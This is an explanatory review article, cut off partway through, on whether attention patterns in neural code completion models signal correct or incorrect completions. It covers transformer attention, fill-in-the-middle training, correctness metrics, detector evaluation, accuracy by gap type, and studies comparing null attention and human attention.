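# Attention-based signals of correctness in neural code completion models

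## What is a code completion model, and when is a completion correct?

A code completion model predicts missing or upcoming source code from the code around it. Editor tools like GitHub Copilot and Cursor use such models to offer suggestions when a programmer pauses typing. These are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge collections of text and code. Their suggestions are sometimes wrong with nothing on the screen to indicate it, so researchers have studied whether a model's internal computation differs measurably between correct and incorrect completions. Much of this work concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different places in its input.

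### One line of Java through a transformer

Consider a small Java method:

```java
static int add(int a, int b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

Suppose a programmer has typed `return a +` and the model must supply `b`. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a symbol, and here `return`, `a` and `+` are three tokens. A real model would also read the method's first line, where `b` appears, but three tokens are enough to follow the arithmetic.

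Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through the stacked layers of a network called a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, and code models still use variants of it. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. In early layers it describes little more than the token itself, but in later layers the hidden state of `+` can also encode that an `a` came before it and that a `return` statement is under way. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input vector, so the hidden state accumulates information from layer to layer.

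The units that move the information are the attention heads. From each token's hidden state, a head computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, with one row per token, they enter the formula

softmax(QK^T / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QK^T holds one score for every pair of tokens, and a high score means that the first token of the pair will draw heavily on the second. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance d, so long vectors would otherwise produce extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores leave the training procedure with almost no gradient to learn from. In their model d was 64, so they divided by 8.

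Softmax turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. If the scaled scores for the token `+` are 2 for `a`, 1 for `return` and 0 for `+` itself, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results, so about two thirds of the weight in its output for `+` goes to `a`.

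The weights for all the tokens form the head's attention map for this input. The map below uses invented scores of 0 and 1 for the middle row. Each row shows how much the token on the left draws on each token along the top.

| | `return` | `a` | `+` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| `a` | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| `+` | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The zeros come from causal masking. Before the softmax, the model sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, and e to the power of minus infinity is 0. Each prediction can then depend only on earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the answer from the next position. Masking also explains the 1.00 in the first row, since the first token can attend only to itself.

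An attention map records how much each token contributes but not what it contributes, which depends on V. Two heads with identical maps can therefore move quite different information.

Transformers run many attention heads in parallel in every layer. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models. Each input produced 720 maps in the version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), 1,152 in the 7-billion version and 1,920 in the 15-billion version. With inputs fixed at 256 tokens, one prediction by the largest model involves about 63 million attention weights, even after leaving out the masked half of each map. Any method that uses attention to detect errors has to condense these weights first.

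The model predicts the next token from a single vector, the final hidden state of the last token, `+`. An output layer converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for `b`, 0.04 for `a`, and tiny amounts for everything else. The model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the input. Then it runs again to predict the semicolon. The loop continues until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024, *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*).

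### Completing from the left and filling a gap

In the example, the model had only the code before the cursor. Programmers often edit in the middle of a file, where the code after the cursor is also useful, but causal masking prevents a model from attending to text that comes later in its input. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, addressed this by reordering the text, without changing the network. They split training documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moved the middle to the end and added marker tokens to show where each part begins.

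For the `add` method with `a + b` missing, the model would receive everything up to `return`, then the semicolon and closing brace, then a marker that opens the middle. It writes `a + b` and then an end token, which signals that the middle now joins the suffix. The code below the gap comes before the gap in the rearranged sequence, so the mask lets the model use that code. Training on a mixture of reordered and ordinary documents did not harm ordinary left-to-right prediction. The rows and columns of an attention map from a gap-filling run keep the rearranged order, so a column near the gap may belong to code from the far end of the file.

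The extra context helps a good deal. In *InCoder*, which had used a similar rearrangement a few months earlier, Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022) removed single lines from Python functions and had the same model restore them, first from the left context alone and then from both sides. With both sides, the share of functions that passed their tests rose from 48.2% to 69.0%, and the share of lines identical to the original rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Van der Heijden, at Delft University of Technology, made the same comparison for completing statements and found an average improvement of 9.9% in identical completions. *SynthCoder*, a 2025 work on training models for gap filling, describes a failure particular to this task, in which completions merely copy the code just before or after the gap.

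The missing code can be anything from one token to a whole function, and some kinds are much harder to predict than others. Research on attention makes particular use of end-of-line prediction, where the correct next token ends the current line.

### Matching the original, passing the tests

The two percentages in the *InCoder* experiment use different definitions of a correct completion. Under exact match, a completion is correct if it is identical to the original code. Researchers usually ignore differences in spacing, as *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) does. Under functional correctness, a completion is correct if the program passes its tests, which are small pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

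Suppose the model completes the Java method with `return b + a;`. The original line was `return a + b;`, so exact match marks the completion wrong. A test that calls `add(2, 3)` and expects 5 succeeds, and so does every other sensible test, because the order of two integers does not affect their sum. (Had `a` and `b` been text strings, Java would have joined them end to end, and the swap would have been a real mistake.)

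*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) makes the general case for judging generated code by tests. Comparing code with one reference solution does not account for the many other programs that do the same job, and developers judge code by whether it passes tests. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

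In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) applied both standards, passing tests and exact match, to the same line completions from 50 open-source Python projects. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 33% of the completions passed all tests and about 24% matched the original. They report that roughly half of the passing completions did not match, and so would count as wrong under exact match, although their totals imply nearer a third.

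Conversely, a completion can match the project's own code exactly and still fail the tests, as 6.89% of the exact matches did in the same data. Spiess and colleagues traced these failures to "flaky" tests, whose outcome varies with network conditions or the order in which they run. Tests can also be too lenient. The completion `return a * b;` passes a test that checks only whether `add(2, 2)` equals 4. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times more tests to HumanEval, and measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, depending on the model and the number of attempts allowed.

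The choice of standard can change which model looks better. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,800 realistic completion tasks. On tasks that involve complex syntax, DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced the first line of the reference solution in 54.33% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 53.33%, nearly a tie. On tests of the whole completion, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 32.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 51.4%, so a matching first line evidently guarantees little about the rest of the completion.

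Exact match is still used mainly because it is easy to compute. Running tests on code from a large project requires installing all its dependencies and building the complete system. *Green AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring similarity to the original on such code and reserving tests for small self-contained problems. Researchers also keep using exact match because new results are easiest to compare with old ones when both use the same measure. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), benchmarks for next-line prediction have tended to use exact match, while those that remove code from a self-contained function can run its tests.

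A single predicted token can hardly be judged except by comparing it with the original code, because half a line of code does not run. Katzy and colleagues therefore call a prediction correct when it equals the token in the original Java file. A detector trained on such labels learns to recognise when the model will reproduce the programmer's choice. If the original line were `return a + b;`, it would learn to treat the `b` in `return b + a;` as an error. Studies of whole generated programs mostly use tests, so their detectors learn something closer to whether the code works, and results from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

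### Judging code before it runs

Researchers look inside the model for signs of a mistake because tests are not always available to check a completion. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests may be unavailable, incomplete, expensive or unsafe to run. Good tests are hard to write for user interfaces, for example, or for systems that run on many machines. Chen and colleagues had earlier built a sealed-off environment to run their model's output, because untrusted code can damage the computer it runs on or leak data from it. They also noted that a programmer using autocomplete has no tests for the suggestion on the screen. Often the surrounding code is also unfinished, in which case even a good test could not run.

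A signal from the model's internal activity would be available at the moment of prediction, without running the code. A code editor could use it to withhold a doubtful suggestion or mark it for closer review. Token probability is one such signal, and the model already computes it, but it may not be well calibrated (predictions with a probability of 0.9 may not be correct nine times in ten).

The usual tool for finding other signals is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. To build one for correctness, researchers run the completion model on thousands of examples and record, for example, the hidden state h of the last token. They label each completion right or wrong by exact match or by tests, then fit the probe to this data. In the simplest case, the probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting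 means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that right completions get high numbers and wrong ones get low numbers. It doesn't change the completion model. Sun and colleagues used a linear classifier of this type on code completion models. After each layer, it predicts whether the model can already output its token, should keep computing, or should stop because the token would be wrong.

Attention maps can serve as the input in place of hidden states, once researchers have condensed them into a manageable number of features.

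A probe has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it, because it may only have memorised the answers. Voronkova and colleagues generated several solutions to most of their programming problems, and they put all solutions to the same problem in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could do well by identifying a problem from the fitting set that the model tends to fail. Success on new examples shows that the model's internal activity contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

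### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, and it can be very misleading. The model that Sun and colleagues studied, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Java, got 14.5% of tokens wrong. A detector that labels every token correct would be 85.5% accurate on that model but would never catch a mistake. Researchers often avoid this problem by using a balanced set, in which half the completions are right and half are wrong, so that guessing scores 50%. Katzy and colleagues did this, with 10,000 examples for each kind of completion.

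Take a balanced set of 100 completions and a detector that flags 40 of them as wrong:

| | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong completions | 30 | 20 |
| 50 right completions | 10 | 40 |

The detector classified 30 wrong and 40 right completions correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, here 30 of 40, or 75%. It matters to anyone acting on a flag, because every false alarm may hide a good suggestion. At a strict threshold, the classifier of Sun and colleagues had a precision of 0.812 for its recommendations to give up, so roughly four in five were justified. Precision does not include the wrong completions that a detector misses, so a detector that raised only one flag in a thousand completions, and got it right, would have a precision of 100%.

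Figures from a balanced set also do not carry over to everyday use. Suppose the detector in the table still flags 60% of wrong completions and 20% of right ones, but is run on 1,000 tokens of which 14.5% are wrong. It flags 87 of the 145 wrong tokens and 171 of the 855 right ones, so its precision drops from 75% to about 34%. Its accuracy is 77%, lower than the 85.5% of a detector that never flags anything.

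ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence on the mix. It applies to detectors that give each completion a score, and it equals the chance that a random correct completion scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct completions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct completion scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% whatever the share of correct completions. In the data of Voronkova and colleagues, that share was as low as 5.9% for one combination of model and benchmark. A detector that gave every completion there the same low score, and so classified them all as incorrect, would have an accuracy of 94.1% and a ROC-AUC of 50%.

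## Which kinds of completion do the models get right most often?

Code completion models do best on short pieces of code that the grammar almost determines, such as the semicolon at the end of a statement. They do worse on names, conditions and whole blocks. To measure such differences, researchers divide completion tasks by length (a token, a line or statement, a block) or by what is missing (a variable name, an operator, a closing bracket). Some benchmarks combine the two. *Mellum* (2025) describes RepoEval as having separate tasks for lines, function bodies and API calls (calls to functions that a library or service provides).

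### Longer gaps

Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) made an early large comparison by length in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*. They hid parts of Java methods and had T5, a general-purpose transformer they trained on code, restore them, counting only exact matches. When up to ten tokens were missing from the end of a line, their best version of T5 restored 66.3% of the gaps. It restored 53.0% when a particular construct was missing, such as the condition of an `if` or the arguments of a method call, and 28.8% when a block of one or two statements was missing. On methods from Android apps, the three figures were 69.3%, 50.8% and 29.7%.

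When only the last token of a line was missing, the models were right more than 95% of the time, because the answer was usually a semicolon or a bracket. Errors add up over longer gaps. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each token right would get five in a row right about 77% of the time. T5 was right only somewhat more than 40% of the time on the last five tokens of a line, probably because a gap that long also includes names and arguments.

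Accuracy can also differ a good deal between gaps of equal length. When the single missing token was the entire condition of an `if`, as in `if (valid)`, or the only argument of a call, T5's accuracy was above 65%, well below its accuracy on final tokens. Today's models are far stronger than T5, but they are still much less accurate on some kinds of gap than on others.

### Ten kinds of gap in Java

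Katzy and colleagues divided completion by what is missing, and in more detail. They used a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, to find thousands of examples of each kind in real Java files. The files came from a collection that excludes StarCoder2's training data, so the model could not simply recall the answers. This snippet has a place for every kind:

```java
boolean done = false;
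if (count > 10 && !done) {
    total += price * 3;
    log("updated");
}
```

| Group | Kind of gap | Example from the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Identifier | `price` |
| Literals (values written directly into the code) | Boolean literal | `false` |
| | String literal | `"updated"` |
| | Numeric literal | `3` |
| Operators | Boolean operator | `&&` |
| | Mathematical operator | `*` |
| | Assignment operator | `+=` |
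| Endings | Closing bracket | the `)` after `"updated"` |
| | End of line | the line break after `3;` |
| Baseline | Random | any short stretch of code |

Earlier research had linked several of these kinds to particular parts of a language model. Attention can often copy an identifier from earlier in the file, but a literal often hasn't appeared yet, so the model must infer it, for example from the stored fact that π is about 3.14. Other researchers had traced such facts to the feed-forward layers, and Katzy and colleagues wanted to see whether attention heads also behave systematically on literals.

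Katzy and colleagues scored only the next token, so a correct start to a long string counts as a success even if the model would have got the rest wrong. StarCoder2's accuracy varied between kinds of completion and dropped for boolean operators and closing brackets. The researchers attribute the drop to the models themselves and leave the explanation to later work. The drop is surprising for closing brackets, because the brackets already open determine how many the code still needs.

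In a small experiment on closing brackets, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, gave CodeLlama-7B 168 unfinished Python lines such as `print(str(str(12`, which needs `)))`. A comment before each line stated what to print, because otherwise the model could reasonably have added another digit to the 12. CodeLlama's vocabulary includes single tokens for runs of two, three and four closing brackets. The model was right every time when the final token held two or four brackets, but only 76.2% of the time when it held three.

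All 20 or so failures came from lines with nine to eleven opening brackets, and none of the four-bracket examples had more than eight, so three brackets only appear harder than four. Miller and colleagues suspect that the model miscounts brackets when they are deeply nested. How CodeLlama splits text into tokens determined which group the deeply nested lines fell into. Ordinary Java rarely nests brackets that deeply, so miscounting may explain little of StarCoder2's drop.

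### Why the end of a line is a special case

Java needs the closing bracket and the semicolon in `log("updated");` but not the line break after them. The whole snippet above would run the same way on one line. (A line break matters in a few places, such as after a comment that begins with `//`.) To predict a line break, a model has to recognise that the code allows one at this point and that a programmer would put one there. Katzy and colleagues therefore describe the task as a blend of program correctness and human convention.

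The errors that exact match records therefore vary in severity. Predicting a space where the programmer started a new line leaves the program working, but predicting a semicolon halfway through a sum spread over two lines breaks it.

The vocabulary can add another kind of harmless error. *An Empirical Analysis of InCoder on the Statement Prediction Task* (van der Heijden, 2022) lists 12 tokens in InCoder's vocabulary that consist only of line breaks and differ in how many breaks they contain and which characters encode them. A model with such a vocabulary can end a line in the right place and still fail an exact token comparison because the programmer left a blank line and the model did not. Attention patterns separate right from wrong predictions best in end-of-line prediction, and part of the difference there could be one of style.

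### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most recent benchmarks that report separate scores by category judge completions by running tests, and their categories are broader than single tokens. SAFIM consists of solutions to competitive programming problems. Its categories are control-flow expressions (such as loop conditions), blocks of an algorithm, and API calls. In *SynConfRoute*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) used it to test models from the Qwen family. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed their tests after the model's first completion was inserted.

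| Language and gap | 3 billion parameters | 32 billion | 480 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, control flow | 0.7 | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Python, block | 23.1 | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| Python, API call | 26.0 | 58.6 | 67.4 |
| Java, control flow | 3.2 | 27.2 | 47.3 |
| Java, block | 18.9 | 18.0 | 32.4 |
| Java, API call | 23.2 | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| C++, control flow | 2.4 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| C++, block | 9.8 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
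| C++, API call | 5.8 | 51.9 | 73.1 |

The two larger models in the table do best on API calls, although the Java and C++ figures come from only 56 and 52 examples. In all three languages, the smallest model does worst on control flow, and the largest does worst on blocks.

The test set-up may partly explain the lowest scores. The 3-billion-parameter model restores 64.7% of single lines in a simpler Python benchmark, and the 32-billion-parameter model restores 64.8%, so the smaller model's score of 0.7% on control flow is suspicious. Thangarajah and colleagues asked for the missing code in a chat-style instruction and capped answers at 50 tokens, a limit they chose for single lines. A small model may fail to return only the fragment that fits the gap, and the cap could cut off a long block.

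The success with API calls does not hold for all code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, ranging from a 350-million-parameter model to GPT-4o, on code with a history of bugs. On average, they correctly completed 17.77% of return statements but only 11.30% of method calls. Such code tends to interact with other parts of a program through calls, and a sample of past bugs will contain the difficult ones.

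DevBench, by Kumarappan and colleagues, has categories closer to daily work. They drew its six kinds of task from records of more than a billion completions in code editors, with extra weight on suggestions that programmers had rejected or heavily edited. The scores are therefore lower than a typical user would experience. The correct completions average almost 12 lines. These are the percentages that passed the tests for the three strongest models, all from April 2026:

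| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using specialised library functions | 37.5 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| Inferring the purpose of the code | 37.6 | 55.5 | 40.1 |
| Translating between code and plain language | 31.5 | 29.3 | 31.5 |
| Completing code with very little context | 54.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Extending a pattern | 48.8 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| Writing complex syntax | 51.4 | 32.4 | 45.7 |

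GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same overall, at 43.5% and 43.3%, because DeepSeek V4 Pro makes up for its weak syntax score by leading by almost 12 points on patterns and almost 18 on the purpose of the code. All three models do worst on translation between code and plain language. Syntax can also be hard for these models. They may find single punctuation marks easy, but DevBench tests nested structures that run over several lines, and the best model fails on nearly half of them.

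### The same model with a different score

Results vary between studies partly because tests cut the text in different places. In the Python line `def main():`, the last three characters can form a single token. If the prompt stops after `def main()`, it ends with a token that rarely comes before a separate colon token in training data, and the model may fail to add the colon. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that prompts ending partway through a token reduce accuracy by 60% to 95% across many models. Tests that always cut between tokens avoid this problem. Token healing, one remedy, deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write it again.

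Spacing that has no effect on the program can also change the result. In *TokDrift* (2025), adding a space after every operator lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Java benchmarks from 43.15% to 34.88%. The wording of the request also affected the score of Thangarajah and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, which was 64.7% with a chat instruction but 55.2% with the special markers for gap filling. Adding one worked example to the chat instruction reduced the score to 56.8%, because the model copied the example's indentation and code patterns.

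The choice of correctness measure affects scores for some kinds of gap more than others. Exact match penalizes differences in line breaks too heavily, for the reasons above, but it may be reasonable for names. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) argues this for single lines in an existing project. The surrounding code determines which objects and functions are available, so a different name usually refers to a different thing. If a model replaces the snippet's `price` with `cost`, the program probably multiplies the wrong number or does not compile.

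Ciniselli and colleagues checked for correct predictions that had been counted as wrong. One of them read 200 predictions counted as wrong in which T5 had been highly confident, and found only three that meant the same as the original code. The data of Spiess and colleagues would suggest far more, because many completions that passed the tests did not match the original. But tests can pass incorrect code, and Ciniselli and colleagues looked only at confident errors, which are mostly short.

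### Synthetic gaps and real programmers

Almost all of these figures come from tests on finished code with a piece removed. Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) compared such tests with real use in *Language Models for Code Completion*. For a year they offered suggestions from three models to more than 1,200 programmers through an editor extension, and treated the line as it stood 30 seconds later as the correct answer. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which rises with the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the suggestion and the final line. InCoder, the best of the three models, scored above 60 in its best language on these tests, but never above 40 in any language in real use.

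Unfinished code gives a model less context than a finished file, and programmers also request completions in places that tests tend to leave out. In a sample that Izadi and colleagues examined by hand, 52% of requests had code to the right of the cursor on the same line, and in about 21% the correct completion required changes to that code. Requests in the middle of a token were another frequent source of failure. Among the 14 most common trigger points, suggestions after `return` did best and those after `/` did worst, probably because a slash can begin a comment, divide two numbers or separate parts of a file path.

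The same sample roughly shows which tokens models get wrong in practice. The researchers attached 1,435 labels for a wrong variable, 1,162 for a wrong function and 1,130 for a wrong literal, but only 144 for faulty syntax. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) similarly found errors concentrated in variable names and programming-language keywords. These are error counts, not error rates, and variable names are so common in code that they would account for many mistakes even if models handled them fairly well.

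Accuracy in real use also depends on which suggestions are counted. In early data from the same extension, van der Heijden found that 21.9% of InCoder's Python suggestions matched the programmer's final line exactly, compared with 51.2% on synthetic gaps. Among the suggestions that programmers accepted, 62.1% matched. This figure is higher because people mostly accept suggestions that already look right to them, but Izadi and colleagues also counted 605 predictions that programmers had not accepted even though they were identical to the final line.

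## Do simple measures of attention track errors?

The simplest way to use attention to detect errors is to reduce the attention maps to one number with a hand-designed rule. Some researchers measure how much attention goes to the first token. Others check whether a model attends to the same words and lines as programmers do. These measures are loosely linked to accuracy, but none reliably separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

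### Attention on the first token

The weights in each row of an attention map sum to 1, even when the input holds nothing relevant to the head. In that case, much of the attention often goes to the first token. Vig and Belinkov, who studied GPT-2 in 2019, called this null attention and filtered it out of their analysis. Later papers mostly call the first token an attention sink.

Null attention lets a head produce almost no output, because the first token's value vector is often close to zero, as *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes. If that token receives 95% of the weight, only the other 5% adds anything to the output. In an experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a single head learned to output nothing for flagged tokens, by directing their attention to one token with a value vector near zero, and to reproduce its input for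 all others. The same head can therefore be idle for one token and active for the next, so it is possible that null attention varies with the quality of a prediction.

There is good evidence that heads with much null attention often do little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the heads with the most first-token attention hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The first token still matters to the model as a whole. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), attention to it prevents over-mixing, in which repeated attention steps blend the tokens' vectors too much. If a model was always trained with a special start marker as its first token, deleting that marker later greatly reduces performance.

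Some researchers doubt that the first token only absorbs spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Null attention can also miss idle heads, because spare attention can go to punctuation as well, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes, and code is full of punctuation. The length of a head's output vector measures idleness more directly, and *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads* uses it alongside first-token attention.

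### CodeGPT in six languages

*Cross-lingual Performance of CodeGPT on the Code Completion Task* (Kuo, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared null attention with accuracy. CodeGPT is a Microsoft model with GPT-2's design, 124 million parameters, and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Kuo used a version trained further on six languages, including Java, Python and Go, and had it predict single tokens, each from the previous 1,024 tokens of code. The test files also included C++, Kotlin and Julia, which were not among the six.

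Kuo defined the null attention ratio of an attention map as the share of rows in which the first token receives a weight of at least 0.9. To limit memory use, Kuo sampled one head per layer for each prediction. The ratios were then averaged over layers 6 to 12, because the earlier layers hardly differed between languages.

The thesis also compares confident successes with confident failures. Kuo used a tuned lens, which turns the hidden state after each layer into a prediction, and called CodeGPT most confident when the first layer's prediction already matched its final answer. For each language, Kuo listed twenty tokens predicted with this confidence, ten correctly and ten incorrectly, then measured null attention on three files for each token. The table shows the averages alongside the overall figures, some of which come from Kuo's poster on the same project.

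| Language | Accuracy (%) | Null attention, arbitrary predictions (%) | Null attention, confident and right (%) | Null attention, confident and wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 69.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Python | 68.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Go | 67.9 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Julia | 65.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| C++ | 64.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Kotlin | 58.3 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

Kuo concluded that null attention rises with accuracy. The correlation between the first two columns of figures is about 0.57, but with only six languages, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. C++ and Julia also break the pattern, since CodeGPT is slightly less accurate on C++ than on Julia but has much more null attention on C++.

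Even a strong correlation across languages would be weak evidence that null attention tracks errors in single predictions. If null attention were always 9.3% in Java and 8.2% in Kotlin, whether the next token was right or wrong, the table would show the same pattern across languages, but the measure could not identify errors within a Java file. Such a pattern could arise because CodeGPT saw a lot of Java in training, which could raise both its accuracy and the number of idle heads without any direct link between them.

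The last two columns compare null attention for right and wrong tokens within each language, and there is no consistent difference. It is higher for the right tokens in Python, Go and Kotlin, and for the wrong ones in Java, C++ and Julia. Null attention varies much more between individual tokens, from 2.7% for a backslash to 22.0% for the fragment `VK`, both in Java. Kuo acknowledges that null attention does not explain the difference between the best and the worst predictions.

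Kuo's calculation of the ratio may hide a link between attention and errors because it averages over all 1,024 rows of a map, although the model predicts from the last token, which has only one row. Two predictions a few tokens apart have nearly the same input, so their ratios would probably be similar even if one were right and the other wrong. A measure based on the last row alone might track errors better.

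The thesis also links confidence to how much null attention varies between layers. The standard deviation averaged 10.2 percentage points for confident predictions and 3.2 for arbitrary ones. This variation cannot be used to detect errors, because it is similar for right and wrong confident predictions. The gap between confident and arbitrary predictions may also be partly an artefact of sample size, since small samples vary more. The figure for arbitrary predictions appears to come from layer averages over 60 heads, and the figure for each confident token from only three files.

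### Words that programmers consider important

Another idea is that a model fails when it overlooks something a programmer would notice. Kou, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2024), using 1,138 short Python tasks from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in each task description, an average of 7 out of about 30. The researchers then ranked the words by their importance to each of six models: InCoder, CodeGen, CodeParrot, PolyCoder, GPT-J and GPT-4.

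Kou and colleagues computed "attention" in 12 ways, only six of which use attention weights. These six add up the weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model reads the task or while it writes the code. Four others use gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's vector. The remaining two change the task description and observe the effect. SHAP deletes words, while BERT masking replaces each word in turn with a guess from the language model BERT, has the code model write the program again, and measures how much the program changed.

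The next table gives the share of tasks that each model solved and its agreement with the programmers, based on the ten highest-ranked words. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The last column uses the last layer's attention weights while the model writes code. GPT-4 has no entry there because OpenAI does not disclose its attention weights.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | BERT masking | SHAP | Attention weights |
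|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.20 | not available |
| CodeGen | 23.7 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| InCoder | 15.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-J | 11.6 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PolyCoder | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CodeParrot | 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

All the models' attention agrees poorly with programmers' attention, and the models that solve more tasks do not agree more. CodeParrot solves the fewest tasks but has the highest agreement in two of the three columns. GPT-4 has the lowest agreement under BERT masking and the highest under SHAP, so its rank depends on the method. Kou and colleagues suggest, based on the BERT masking result, that GPT-4 may have developed a different way of reasoning.

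To see whether attention could explain errors, Kou and colleagues took 211 wrong programs, 172 by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4, and compared each with its BERT masking scores. They found an explanation for 57 of them, or 27%, in five patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| The model does not attend to a condition | 6 |
| It does not attend to a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
| It does not attend to the operation, such as "count" | 6 |
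| It does not attend to a type of data | 7 |
| It attends to the right word but writes the wrong code for it | 25 |

In one task, CodeGen had to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. Its program required at least one "b", and none of the words in "followed by zero or more" had high scores. In the largest group, which had 25 cases, a check for overlooked words would have found nothing wrong. For example, when a task asked for the nth Bell number (a sequence from combinatorics), CodeGen attended to "bell" but computed a factorial. The model missed something in 32 of the 211 programs, about 15%. The patterns explained only 3 of GPT-4's 39 errors. The errors they could not explain included undefined variables, wrong array indexes and infinite loops.

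Kou and colleagues describe inspecting only wrong programs, so it is unclear how often the same patterns appear in correct ones, though they could well be common there. Across all tasks, CodeGen's ten highest-scoring words under BERT masking included 68.9% of the words that programmers had marked. A typical task has seven marked words, so about two would be missing from the top ten. Many correct programs must also have marked words missing, unless these gaps are heavily concentrated in the failures.

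BERT masking also makes the first four patterns somewhat circular. A word gets a low score if replacing it barely changes the program. If a program does not account for the words "zero or more", replacing them will probably not change it, so the low score may just reflect the same error. The method is also far slower than reading attention weights during a prediction, because the model must generate a new program for each word.

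*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) links attention weights to errors through program length. In five code models, the share of attention on the task description fell as the model wrote more code. Wrong programs were longer on average than correct ones for tasks of equal difficulty. The paper concludes that diluted attention can lower accuracy. Another possible explanation is that a model without a good solution writes more code, which reduces the description's share of attention because there is more code to attend to.

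### Where developers look

Marking words after the fact may not capture how people read. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) recorded the eye movements of 25 developers over 92 sessions in an ordinary code editor. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar code, such as what a function returns for the input -13 or whether two threads can block each other forever. The study gave the same files and questions to CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, using larger versions of CodeGen and InCoder than Kou and colleagues did.

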